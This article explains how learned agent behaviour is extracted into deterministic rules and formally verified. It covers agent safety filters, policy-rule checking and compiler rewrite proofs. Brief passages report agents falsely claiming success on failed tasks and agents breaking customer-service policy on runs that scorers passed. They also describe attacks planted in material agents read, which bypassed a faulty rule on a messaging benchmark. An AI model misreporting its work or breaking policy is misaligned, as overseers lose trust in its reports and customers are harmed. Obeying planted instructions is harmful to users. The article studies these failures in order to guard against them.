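# What formal verification can guarantee when learned behaviour is turned into deterministic rules

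## Learned patterns, deterministic rules and proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers developed it for things that people design explicitly, such as digital circuits and safety-critical software. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes instead from numerical parameters that a training procedure fitted to examples, so a reviewer will find no line of code that explains why the model refused a request.

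One way to apply formal verification to learned behaviour is to observe the model, write down a regularity in its behaviour as an ordinary rule, check that rule with tools made for ordinary code, and then let the rule handle that part of the work. Recent systems do this for agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions such as sending an email or updating a record. The resulting guarantee is hard to define because it combines proof, statistics, and an assumption about inputs nobody has seen yet.

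### From pattern to rule

A company might use an agent to handle outgoing mail and keep a trace of every run, meaning the recorded inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcome. An analyst reading the traces notices that the agent has refused nearly every request to send a confidential file to somebody outside the firm. This is a learned pattern, which is a regularity in data or in the behaviour of a trained model or agent that nobody wrote down as a rule. The analyst then writes it as "if the data is confidential and the recipient is external, refuse". This is now a candidate rule, an explicit condition and action that somebody has proposed but that does not yet decide anything. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as an example of what its system can express. The system is a safety filter that revises its own rulebook while an agent is in use.

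A computer can apply the rule only if the rule's words have fixed meanings. Nguyen and colleagues represent each agent action as a record with eight parts (actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool) and draw the possible values from fixed lists. For example, the sensitivity of the data is public, confidential or, if the trace doesn't indicate it, unknown. The computer can then apply the rule with two lookups.

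Systems turn traces into enforced rules in much the same way, though some merge or skip steps. Developers record traces, and a person, a learning algorithm or an LLM extracts candidate rules from them. Quick checks remove candidates that are malformed or disagree with the recorded cases. Where someone can state a requirement exactly, a verifier tries to prove that the rule meets it. Evidence then accumulates on how often the rule is right, and if there is enough, the operator promotes the rule, giving it authority over decisions. A guard, which is a check that runs alongside the rule, then determines whether the rule may answer a given input. Inputs the guard rejects go to a fallback, typically the original model or a person. If later outcomes contradict the rule, the operator demotes it, removing its authority.

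*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), a preprint from the company RightNow AI, describes one of the more complete versions of this approach. The software records an agent, looks for small programs that reproduce its answers, and replays every distinct recorded input through each candidate program. It sends unfamiliar inputs back to the agent and uses the new answers in the next round of extraction. Most of its checking, however, is testing by replay against recorded cases.

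### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

Before anyone can prove that a rule behaves "as intended", somebody has to say what that means. A specification is a precise statement of the property that a rule or network must satisfy. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write it as a pair of formulas: a precondition φ, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which picks out the acceptable outputs. If f is the component under study and f(φ) stands for the set of all outputs it produces on inputs in φ, then f meets the specification when

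f(φ) ⊆ ψ,

that is, when every one of those outputs is acceptable. For the mail agent, φ could be all records with confidential data and an external recipient, and ψ the single answer "refuse". The component f is then the whole rulebook, since a second rule could spoil the answer of the first.

Testing runs f on a finite sample from φ. Even with a small vocabulary, the sample covers little of φ, since eight fields with ten possible values each allow a hundred million distinct records. For a neural network that takes images or sensor readings, φ usually contains infinitely many inputs. Formal verification aims to cover all of them by reasoning about the conditions that define φ instead of trying each input.

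A counterexample is a specific input or state on which a property fails, and a single one refutes the property. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025), a survey of proof methods for learned robot controllers, distinguishes verification from falsification, the deliberate search for counterexamples. A search that finds none gives some confidence in the property but guarantees nothing, because an untested input may still fail. Model checking, a standard verification technique, avoids this problem by exploring every possible execution of a discrete model of the system. It either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

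A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it settles every case it is given. Singh and colleagues note that state-of-the-art verifiers for neural networks are generally incomplete, so they can fail to prove a specification that holds, but the network satisfies any specification they do prove. A report that treats unproved specifications as false therefore understates what the network can do. An unsound verifier is more dangerous than an incomplete one because its approvals are not guarantees.

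The mail rule can illustrate a small proof. Suppose the rulebook also contains an older rule that allows any email from an authorised sender. Nguyen and colleagues say that two rules conflict when they give opposite decisions on at least one common event. These two rules conflict when an authorised employee sends a confidential file to an outside address, because that record satisfies both conditions. The analyst repairs the rulebook by narrowing the older rule to internal recipients. A record could then trigger both rules only if its recipient were both internal and external, which is impossible because the recipient field holds one value. This proves, without any data, that the two rules never conflict on any of the hundred million records, or however many the vocabulary allows.

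### Deterministic, verified, correct

People who call a rule "guaranteed" may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The rule is *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same record, because it applies a fixed test to fixed fields. This property does not extend to the process that fills in those fields. Nguyen and colleagues use an LLM to turn free-text events into records, and they state explicitly that their guarantee begins only after this step. If the LLM mislabels a supplier's address as internal, the rule will treat it as internal every time it checks that record.

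A rule is *verified* if somebody has proved that it satisfies a written property, such as never contradicting another rule in the rulebook. This is a theorem about the rules' text and vocabulary.

The rule is *correct* if it makes the right decision on future cases. This cannot be proved from the rule alone, because the right decision depends on what the company or the person harmed by a leak would want, or on what the law requires, and the future cases are not yet known.

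A rule can be deterministic and verified and still be wrong. In January the finance director, who has authorisation, sends the confidential ledger to the firm's outside auditors. The rulebook blocks the message every time because the recipient is external, yet the proof of no conflict still holds. The repair that made the proof possible caused the error, since the older rule would have allowed the message. The analyst could instead have removed the conflict by blocking only senders without authorisation. That rulebook would also have passed verification, so choosing the right repair requires knowledge of the company's affairs.

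Swapping "allow" and "refuse" in every rule of any conflict-free rulebook produces another conflict-free rulebook, because rules conflict only when they overlap and disagree, and swapping both decisions preserves agreement. A rulebook that sends every confidential file to strangers and blocks everything harmless can therefore pass the same check. Avoiding conflicts is worthwhile, since a rulebook that both allows and refuses the same action is useless, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are good. Other properties are more informative, and the value of a proof depends largely on which property someone chose to specify.

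Nguyen and colleagues' rules were deterministic and free of conflict in every test case, but they were still wrong in a fair share of them. The tests used unseen events that the rules covered and measured performance with F1, which reaches 1 only when there are no false positives or false negatives. By the last round, the rules scored 0.81 on one benchmark of agent safety and 0.76 on another, beating the LLM-based filters in the comparison by 0.02 and 0.09 respectively. Some of the errors may come from the LLM that fills in the records, but the scores do not separate these from errors in the rules.

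Copying a model faithfully does not make a rule correct either. Parity is the share of inputs on which an extracted rule gives the same answer as the system it came from. Jaber and Jaber ran their software on a stream of 300 support tickets, built from 56 distinct texts, and found 96.9% parity with the agent on inputs they had already recorded. Yet 53.8% of the extracted programs' answers differed from the labels the stream's designers had intended. The agent recognised only three of the stream's six ticket categories, and the programs copied that limitation.

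Evidence for correctness comes from examples. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the examples behind a pattern. If the company's traces all date from months when no audit was under way, they contain no legitimate confidential messages to outsiders, so a rule that fails on such messages can look flawless on the traces. A difference between the training distribution and the inputs met in use is called distribution shift. Statistics gathered before the shift describe the old inputs. Applying them to the new ones requires an assumption, and the proof that the rules never conflict does not support it.

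### Why people want rules at all

One reason to replace a capable model with a two-line condition is reproducibility. An LLM at its usual settings can give different answers to the same question. Jaber and Jaber recorded an agent that sorts an inbox, giving it each input at least twice. Its classifications never varied, but its priority ratings were consistent on only 92.5% of the recorded steps, and its free-text summaries on 17.5%. For an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, an operator would like to know in advance what the filter will do, and to be able to replay the decision afterwards and get the same result.

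Deterministic rules are also easier to audit. A compliance officer can read the mail rule, have it changed if they disagree with it, and identify which condition caused a refusal. When a model refuses, its explanation is also model output and may not describe what caused the refusal.

Replacing LLM calls with rules can also save time and money. The ticket-sorting agent that Jaber and Jaber measured took about 0.9 seconds and cost $0.000056 per decision. Nguyen and colleagues report that testing a record against a rule with three conditions takes about a quarter of a millisecond. The two figures come from different systems, and the second leaves out the LLM call that may be needed to produce the record, so the true saving depends on how many fields software can fill in directly. Jaber and Jaber report that handling their 300 tickets cost $0.002775 with extracted programs and $0.017692 without,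 a factor of 6.4. They calculated the higher figure from measured prices rather than from a second run, and the tickets repeated often by design. The total saving was about a cent and a half, which matters mainly to firms that handle millions of tickets.

The last reason is that properties of rules can be proved. Verifying a neural network directly is hard, though feasible in some cases, and for the networks behind current LLM agents, nobody can write down most of the properties that matter in terms of raw inputs. A rule over a small, fixed vocabulary is easy to reason about exhaustively. The main drawback is that this vocabulary limits what the rules can express. If no field records that a recipient is under contract as an auditor, no rule can make the exception for auditors, however many traces show the need for it.

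### Earlier ways of turning experience into rules

The idea is much older than language models. Soar, a general problem-solving program that *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) dates to the early 1980s, turned its own deliberation into rules. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell describe the mechanism in *Chunking in Soar* (1985). When Soar's existing rules did not determine the next step, it set up a subgoal and searched for an answer. It then built a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions were the facts that were used in the search and had existed before the subgoal began, and its action was the result. Soar replaced the names of particular objects with variables so that the chunk could apply to similar situations. The next time such a situation arose, the rule fired without any search. Laird and colleagues knew that a chunk might be too general or too specific, and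 they mention earlier relatives, including the reusable action sequences of the planning program STRIPS in 1972.

In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) argued that a learner can justify a general rule from a single example if it first proves why the example fits the concept being learned. The proof draws on background knowledge called a domain theory. In one case, a red box sits safely on a blue end table. The proof uses the box's volume and density and the default weight of an end table, 5 units, but not the colours. The resulting rule is that anything whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table. The deduction is valid, but the rule is guaranteed only where the domain theory is true. If an end table weighs only 2 units, the rule can give the wrong answer even though every step of the proof is valid. Mitchell and colleagues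 thought it unrealistic to expect such a strong domain theory for most real-world tasks.

The other tradition uses many examples instead of a theory. RIPPER, William Cohen's 1995 algorithm, induces readable sets of if-then rules from labelled data, and Nguyen and colleagues still use it for comparison. Process mining reconstructs an organisation's workflow from its event logs. Computer security researchers have mined access rules from records of who opened what, though a known worry is that sparse logs yield rules that permit too much. Rules learned from examples have no deductive justification. They fit the recorded cases, but many different rules usually fit the same cases.

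## Extracting candidate rules and removing the ones that cannot work

Much of the work in extracting rules is deciding which parts of a recorded run are evidence for a rule. Besides the steps the task needed, a trace of an LLM agent contains failed attempts, lookups whose results the agent never used, and steps that could have come in a different order. The run may also have failed without anyone noticing. Even after an extractor has sorted this out, some of the rules it proposes will be impossible to enforce.

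### Deciding whether a run succeeded

A run is worth imitating only if it worked. The agent's own report is weak evidence of that, because agents sometimes report success on tasks they have failed. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Zep AI, describes the company's service for turning traces into Skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up and follow. A Skill is advice to a model and doesn't bind it as a deterministic rule would, but both need evidence that the run they came from worked.

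The service stores the reported outcome of a run separately from its verification level. The three levels are unverified, verified only by the agent, and verified by an independent party, such as a tool, an authorised person or an external test suite. The service sets the level from the identity of whoever submits the verdict and ignores any level the submitter claims, so an agent cannot label its own verdict as independent. Only independently verified successes can support a new Skill. Failed runs can serve as contrast and support a warning about how a procedure goes wrong, but they cannot support a step in the procedure. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that this authenticates the source of a verdict without proving that the verdict is true.

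An independent verdict can also be correct but cover less than the extractor needs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, examined 239 simulated customer-service conversations that a benchmark's automatic scorer had passed. In 52 of them, the agent had broken the shop's written policy. Most of the 52 involved an agent relying on a single "yes" from the customer to make a second change, which a lenient reading of the policy might allow. On a strict reading, an extractor that learned from all 239 runs would take more than a fifth of its examples from runs that broke the policy.

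### Finding the steps that mattered

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026), a preprint from the Swiss university EPFL and the company Binome Technologies, gives the most detailed account of the next step. The system it describes takes several traces of the same task and produces a workflow, a program of tool calls in which a model decides only what the traces leave open. The workflow's branch points contain candidate rules of the form "if this holds, take that path". An LLM following written instructions does most of the analysis.

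The first difficulty is interpreting repeated calls. An agent that calls a search tool seven times may be retrying the same search or looking up seven songs. The number of calls is the same in both cases, so the system compares their arguments. If the arguments vary slightly until one call succeeds, the earlier calls were retries and only the last one counts. If each call has a distinct argument, such as a song title, all of them belong to the task. If only a page number advances, the calls form a loop. Zep's service similarly counts a failure and its successful retry as one piece of evidence for a Skill.

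The system also drops lookups that no later step depends on. For example, agents often read a tool's documentation before using it, but a finished workflow doesn't need to. El Yadouni and Li measured this kind of waste in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Across 56 recurring scenarios, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up a median of 51.4% of the calls. The figure is approximate because some exact repeats may be legitimate checks on the effect of a change.

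Call B may follow call A because it needs A's result, or only because the agent had to do one of them first, so the order of the remaining steps is not reliable evidence of a dependency either. The system makes A a prerequisite of B only if some argument of B contains a value that A alone could have supplied. This means ruling out the user's request, fixed background information, the tool's default values and every other earlier call as sources of that value. If another source remains plausible, the system marks the link as suspected and imposes no order.

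El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified, fully mechanical version of this test on 15,775 known dependencies in synthetic travel-booking dialogues. Of the links it proposed, 92.8% were real, and it found 94.3% of the real ones. When every call was instead assumed to depend on the one just before it, only 58.4% of the links were real. The mechanical version left an average of 8.2 possible sources for each value and then picked the most recent. When it picked at random in a follow-up experiment, the share of real links fell to 40.3%, so the results mainly support a simple recency heuristic. Only the LLM performs the full exclusion of other origins. It got 248 of 250 links right, but this was a single run, and El Yadouni and Li did not release its individual predictions.

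### Finding the condition behind a branch

A trace shows which path the agent took but often not why. El Yadouni and Li worked through two tasks, one of which was requesting money on the payment app Venmo. In two of the three runs of this task, the agent found the recipient in the Venmo friend list, and in the third it used the phone's contacts. The traces didn't show why the agent used one or the other, so the system left that choice to a model instead of inventing a condition. The rest of the workflow was fixed, and the three runs shrank from 34 calls to 11.

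In each test, the workflow could take only the branches seen in two of the three runs and was executed on the remaining run. It passed 15 of 21 checks overall, including all seven for each of two held-out runs. The other held-out run needed the contacts branch, which neither of the other runs had used, so the workflow stopped without sending a request. That is a reasonable way to fail, but the experiment covers only one task, and hand-written code specific to that task replaced the model at the open choice.

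Running each branch alone showed that the phone contacts were enough in all three cases, which contradicted the original claim that the task needed both branches. The first correction of that claim was also wrong, because the test program had dropped an argument from the friend search. Traces record the path an agent took but give little evidence about which other paths would have worked. A condition extracted from them may therefore describe one agent's habit rather than a requirement of the task.

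The second task was to apply a to-do list of songs to a Spotify playlist, and the system refused to produce a workflow for it. The logs recorded the calls for adding and removing songs under one name, and the agent had read the documentation for both in every run, so the traces could not show whether the songs should be added or removed. The system is instructed not to leave such a choice to a model at run time when the effect is irreversible and the options are opposites, because that model would have even less evidence. El Yadouni and Li do not report how often the system refuses across the 56 scenarios.

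### Replacing particular values with general ones

A recorded run contains names, dates and account numbers specific to that run, and an extractor has to generalise them, as Soar did with its variables. El Yadouni and Li assign each argument one of five origins: a constant, the user, an earlier call, a fixed calculation or a model's judgment. They choose the origin by how the value behaves rather than by its name. For example, an account password may be constant across runs, but the access token that a login returns can expire, so the workflow has to fetch it each time.

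In Zep's service, one LLM role proposes a Skill, replaces specific values with placeholders, and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code then checks that the cited events exist, and a second LLM role judges whether they support the claim. Scanners reject proposals that contain personal data. They also reject proposals that contain instructions from a tool's output, because an outsider who can influence what the agent reads might otherwise plant a procedure. If only one task attempt supports the Skill, it also may not contain identifiers from that attempt or apply beyond the tools and environment the attempt involved.

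Chalef and colleagues report that Skills extracted from a strong model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. But the weaker models attempted the same tasks as the strong model, and most of the gain came on tasks the strong model had solved. The main experiments did not test whether the Skills help on new tasks, which is the purpose of general values.

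LLMs often write rules that are too specific or too abstract. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a conference paper from Tianjin University and Singapore Management University, describes a system that detects harm an agent has just caused, tells the agent how to undo it, and generates a rule against repeating it. In one experiment, GPT-5 also wrote the detection rules, using three hand-written samples and some examples of risky tasks. Some were too specific, such as a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which misses every other object that is dangerous there. Others were too abstract, such as a rule that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, which gives little idea of what to stop and raises false alarms.

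Even so, the generated rules worked fairly well. They detected 85% of the incidents caused by coding agents, 96% of those in a simulated household and 89% of those in a web browser. Hand-written rules, tested in separate runs, detected about 96%, 100% and 94%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to review and correct generated rules. Their rules are written in natural language and an LLM decides whether each one applies, so even a rule that is too vague leads to some sort of judgment. Deterministic code can't make that judgment and would apply the fork rule only to forks.

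### Learning rules from corrections

When a user corrects an agent, the extractor doesn't have to infer from outcomes what went wrong, but it still has to work out which tasks the correction applies to. "Clean up temporary files before finishing" might apply to every future task or only to the current project. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Notre Dame, IBM Research and Tencent AI Lab, describes a system that turns such remarks into rules. An LLM extracts the requested behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares it with the rules already stored, so that a later correction can revise an earlier one.

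Each rule then gets one of four treatments. If the requirement is simple, applies everywhere and has no conditions or exceptions, ordinary code may check it. If judging compliance takes interpretation, an LLM checks it. A rule that is clear but has no reliable check goes to the agent as advice. A rule whose meaning remains ambiguous stays inactive, and the agent never sees it. The first category is narrow enough that the mail rule from the previous section, which has two conditions, would probably not qualify.

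Before a check becomes active, the system generates example cases in which the agent complies with the rule, violates it, or does something the rule does not cover. A separate LLM call reviews whether the check preserves the rule's meaning and labels the examples without seeing the expected labels, so that it cannot just approve them. The check becomes active only if the labels agree and the check gives the expected result on every example. After up to three failed revisions, the rule either stays as advice or becomes inactive. Because language models write both the examples and the labels, their agreement shows that models interpret the wording consistently, but that interpretation may still differ from what the user meant.

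Zhou and colleagues tested the system with simulated users who corrected the agent during a learning phase and then gave no more feedback. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a learned preference in 34.7% of test rounds with the system, compared with 73.6% with the best competing memory system. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 68.8% of rounds with the system and 88.1% with the best competitor. Much of the benefit came from enforcing the rules, since Luna still violated preferences in 49.8% of rounds when it received the relevant rules as text with no checks.

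### Static checks on candidate rules

A static check examines a rule without running it. Yu and colleagues study such checks in a system that extracts rules from written policies, such as an airline's terms for changing a booking, and blocks tool calls that break them. Although these rules don't come from traces, an LLM proposes them and fixed code enforces them exactly as written, so any system that works this way risks the same defects. The company has published the rules it enforced but not its code.

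The system, NOMOS, works in four passes.

1. The first splits the policy into clauses.
2. In the second, an LLM turns clauses into candidate rules. This is the only pass that uses a model, and because the model's answers vary, the system runs it five times and later keeps only candidates that a majority of the runs produced.
3. The third checks each candidate and repairs or rejects it.
4. The fourth writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

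In the second pass, the LLM can only write rules that block certain tools under a certain condition, which it must choose from a list that a person prepared in advance. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely and sometimes reversed them, blocking the permitted case. The fixed list stopped these reversals. The third pass also takes little work because the list comes with two tables. One gives the tools that can lift the block for each condition, and the other gives the arguments each condition needs to read.

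Let T be the set of tools a candidate rule covers and S the set of tools available in the domain. Let E be the tools that can lift the rule's block, R the arguments its condition reads, and P(t) the arguments that tool t accepts. Three of the checks are then short set operations.

*The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it.* This happens when T and E overlap. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the LLM turned this into a rule blocking all tools until authentication. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got started. The repair replaces T with T \ E, which unblocks those two tools and leaves the rest of the rule in place.

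*The rule reads an argument the tool does not take.* For a given tool t, this means that R is not empty but R ∩ P(t) is empty. For example, the airline's insurance condition applies to cancellations, but several candidate rules included it for the tool that changes flights, which does not take the argument the condition reads. The system removes t from the rule and rejects the rule if no tools remain.

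*Nothing can lift the block.* E is not empty, but E ∩ S is empty. For example, one candidate rule required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tools. The rule would have blocked calls forever, so the system rejects it.

Two further checks deal with rules that apply too broadly. One lets rules require the customer's confirmation only for tools that change data, so checking a flight's status needs no approval. The other rejects any rule that covers every tool if the system cannot narrow it down. The counts for the two policies were as follows.

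| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Reads an argument the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition nothing can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total with a structural defect | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The extraction worked better than the number of enforced rules suggests, because the five runs mostly proposed the same rules. Of the 79 airline candidates, the system merged 42 as duplicates, rejected 27 and enforced 10. Of the 53 retail candidates, it merged 45, rejected 3 and enforced 5. It rejected a few of the candidates because too few runs had proposed them.

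The effect of the checks is clearer when they are removed. Yu and colleagues switched off the third pass for a separate set of candidates, and 8 of the 14 rules in the resulting airline rulebook and 3 of the 5 in the retail rulebook could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates referred to an argument the tool did not accept, and one of its finished rules would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

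These checks prove that, if the two tables are right, no single rule that passes has any of the listed defects, whatever the customer says later. The tables are therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold. For example, if someone forgot to list a login tool as a way of lifting the authentication block, the rule could block that tool and still pass.

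The proof also covers each rule separately, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock together. This happens if the first blocks tool A until B has run and the second blocks B until A has run. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own list of conditions, and the system loaded it without reporting a problem.

The checks also do not compare a rule with the meaning of its source. The airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The extracted rule blocked every use of the flight-change tool on a basic economy booking, including upgrades. It passed every structural check and took effect. An LLM judge's review of a sample of blocked calls against the full policy revealed four wrongful refusals. The hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so comparing the two rulebooks could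 not have exposed it.

### Replaying old transcripts

Some rules run without error but do the opposite of what the policy intends. In a trial on a telecom policy, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because its condition was on the list, the tool existed and the arguments matched.

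Yu and colleagues found the faulty rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without rules, and checking which of its calls the new rules would have refused. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. It also applied to a tool for resuming a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. A reviewer should therefore judge each pairing of rule and tool separately, since deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction.

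Replay needs no model calls, and the rules give the same verdict each time. But it provides only statistical evidence about the recorded conversations and no guarantee for new ones. A rule that refuses a call in a successful run may be correct, because agents can pass a benchmark while breaking policy, as the retail runs showed. After a refusal, a live agent would also have tried something else, while the transcript continues as if the call had been allowed.

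The system flags a pairing when it refuses at least 90% of such calls, a threshold justified by the one faulty rule found during development. It flagged nothing on the airline and retail policies, although one airline pairing refused 5 of 6 calls. Most refusals there and in retail occurred because the agent made a second change without asking again, which the rule was meant to stop. Another airline pairing covered a tool that no successful run used, so replay could not test it. The evidence that replay finds bad rules is therefore limited to the single case from development.

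### What the surviving rules did

Yu and colleagues tested the rules by running an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter open model through simulated customer-service conversations, with and without the rules. They counted violations using a separate, hand-written set of rules. In the airline conversations, the agent without rules made 353 calls that changed data, and 234 of them (66.3%) violated the policy. With the rules in force, 3 of the 116 such calls that went through violated it (2.6%). In retail, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) to 40 of 582 (6.9%).

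The airline agent thus made about a third as many changes as before, and the rules refused 226 attempts. A gate that blocked everything would also produce no violations, so the violation rate should be read alongside a measure of useful work. The share of airline tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference could be due to chance. The gain in tasks completed on two, three or four repeated attempts was statistically significant. Retail task completion changed little, from 52.4% to 50.2%. The original violation rates also depend on how strictly one reads the confirmation requirement. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the original rate was 36.8% for the airline agent and 13.6% for the retail agent, and the rules reduced these to 2.6% and 5.3%.

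The harm was much greater in another experiment, in which outsiders had planted instructions in material the agent would read. On a workplace-messaging benchmark, one extracted rule was meant to restrict whom the agent could contact, but it checked an argument that several tools lacked. The rule therefore silently allowed everything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. A static check found the mismatch and substituted a broader condition, after which no attacks succeeded. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack present dropped from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule allowed only recipients and links that the user had named, but normal office work often involves contacting people or opening pages that the agent has just read about. Replay was not run on this benchmark.

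The airline and retail figures also leave out requirements that nobody turned into a rule. The LLM proposed candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in retail. The retail violation rate under the rules was originally 3.3%, but an audit then found two requirements missing from the hand-written checker: refunds must go to a permitted payment method, and customers cannot exchange an item for itself. Adding them to the checker roughly doubled the rate, because the extracted rulebook had no rule for either one. Static checks and replay examine only the candidates they receive, so they cannot detect a rule that the extractor never proposed.

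## Rules that can be proved for every input

NOMOS could not check whether its rules matched the airline's policy, because the policy exists only in English. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, are much better suited to this kind of check because researchers have described mathematically what many of the instructions inside a compiler do. A verifier can therefore compare a candidate rule with an exact statement of what the rule must preserve. This lets an extractor start from a single example and produce a rule that is proved for every input.

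### Rewrite rules in a compiler

LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, first translates a program into an intermediate language and improves it there. Many of the improvements are peephole optimisations, rules that replace a few related instructions with cheaper ones that do the same job. Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, give the example of multiplying by 2048. Moving a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so the compiler can shift the number 11 places instead. The general rule is

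C is a power of two ⊨ z × C ⇒ z ≪ log₂(C).

The part before ⊨ is the precondition, which limits when the rule may apply. The left side is the pattern the compiler looks for, and the right side is the replacement. C is a constant that the compiler can read in the program. The value of z is usually unknown until the program runs, so the rule has to work for every value of z.

LLVM's developers have written these rules by hand in more than 50,000 lines of C++, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Mukherjee and Regehr note that a random-testing campaign found more bugs in this component than in any other part of LLVM. A new rule usually starts when somebody notices one piece of code that could be more efficient. A developer then works out how far the improvement generalises, a step that Mukherjee and Regehr consider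 particularly error-prone.

### What the replacement must preserve

Requiring both sides to give the same result for every input is stricter than a compiler needs, because some operations have undefined behaviour. Dividing by zero causes *immediate* undefined behaviour, which means LLVM's rules allow the program to do anything from then on. Other errors produce a *poison* value. For example, an addition can be flagged as never overflowing, and if it does overflow, the result is poison. Poison spreads through later calculations and causes immediate undefined behaviour if the program uses it to choose a branch.

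The standard specification is therefore refinement. A second paper from the same group, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, defines it by three conditions that must hold for every input:

- If the old code triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns poison, the new code may return any value but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
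- If the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

Menendez and Nagarakatte (2016), in *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM*, give a simplified formula that treats all undefined behaviour alike:

for all inputs, φ ∧ δₛ ⇒ δₜ ∧ (ιₛ = ιₜ).

Here φ is the precondition, δₛ and δₜ mean that the old and new code are well defined, and ιₛ and ιₜ are their results.

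Alive, a tool from 2015, checks this condition for rules written in its own notation. Course notes from the University of Washington credit it with bringing such proofs to LLVM's peephole rules at production scale. Its successor, Alive2, compares LLVM code before and after a transformation. This method, called translation validation, checks each result of a compiler instead of proving the whole compiler correct. Both tools turn the condition into a formula and give it to a solver, which looks for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the replacement is correct within the limits of the encoding.

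The talk *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026) showed Alive accepting the replacement of a 32-bit division by 8192 with a right shift of 13 places. The speakers then changed the divisor to 1 but kept the shift, and Alive returned the counterexample x = 1, for which the division gives 1 and the shift gives 0.

### One example, every constant

Liao and colleagues introduce their generalisation system, LPG, with a rewrite that is hard to generalise by eye:

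((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 ⇒ (x AND 94) XOR 53.

AND and XOR work on each binary digit separately. AND gives 1 where both numbers have a 1, and XOR gives 1 where they differ. The right side saves one operation, but the number 53 does not appear on the left. In binary, 173 is 10101101 and 94 is 01011110. They share ones in only two places, so 173 AND 94 is 00001100, or 12, and 12 XOR 57 is 53. This suggests a general rule:

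C4 = (C1 AND C2) XOR C3 ⊨ ((x XOR C1) AND C2) XOR C3 ⇒ (x AND C2) XOR C4.

The proof uses the fact that AND distributes over XOR, so (A XOR B) AND M equals (A AND M) XOR (B AND M). Where M has a 1, both expressions give A XOR B, and where M has a 0, both give 0. Therefore

((x XOR C1) AND C2) XOR C3
= ((x AND C2) XOR (C1 AND C2)) XOR C3
= (x AND C2) XOR ((C1 AND C2) XOR C3)
= (x AND C2) XOR C4.

The third line follows because the grouping of XORs does not affect the result. The argument holds for numbers of any length. With 32-bit numbers, x and the three constants can take 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, and these four lines cover all of them.

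A wrong rule could fit the same example. Since 53 is also 57 − 4, an extractor might propose C4 = C3 − 4, which works for every x as long as the constants are 173, 94 and 57. But if C1 is 0, x = 0 gives 57 on the left and 53 on the right. A verifier would find an input like this and reject the rule.

### How LPG generalises a rewrite

LPG uses an LLM to propose more general versions of a rewrite and conventional tools to check them. Liao and colleagues illustrate its four stages with a request from LLVM's issue tracker that a maintainer had not known how to generalise. The original code negates, shifts and combines numbers to produce a 64-bit result that is all ones if any of the last six bits of x is 1, and all zeros otherwise. Testing those six bits directly takes less computation.

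1. *Constants.* The LLM replaces two numbers with symbols. The first is 63, which selects the last six bits, and becomes C1. The second is the shift distance, 8, which becomes C2. The LLM also adds preconditions: C1 must be an unbroken row of ones at the low end, and C2 must lie between the number of ones in C1 and 32.
2. *Structure.* The LLM replaces the calculation that selects the bits with any value V from 0 to C1. The rule now applies however the program obtained V.
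3. *Constraints.* LPG removes an unnecessary precondition and the flags that promise no overflow. It also raises the upper limit on the shift from 32 to 64 minus the number of ones in C1.
4. *Width.* LPG replaces the fixed width of 64 bits with a variable W.

In the original case, the new limit on the shift is 58. Negating a number from 1 to 63 gives a 64-bit number whose top 58 bits are all ones. The shift has to fill the lowest six bits with some of those ones, which every distance from 6 to 58 does. When Liao and colleagues posted the rule in the issue thread, an LLVM maintainer confirmed that it was correct and general.

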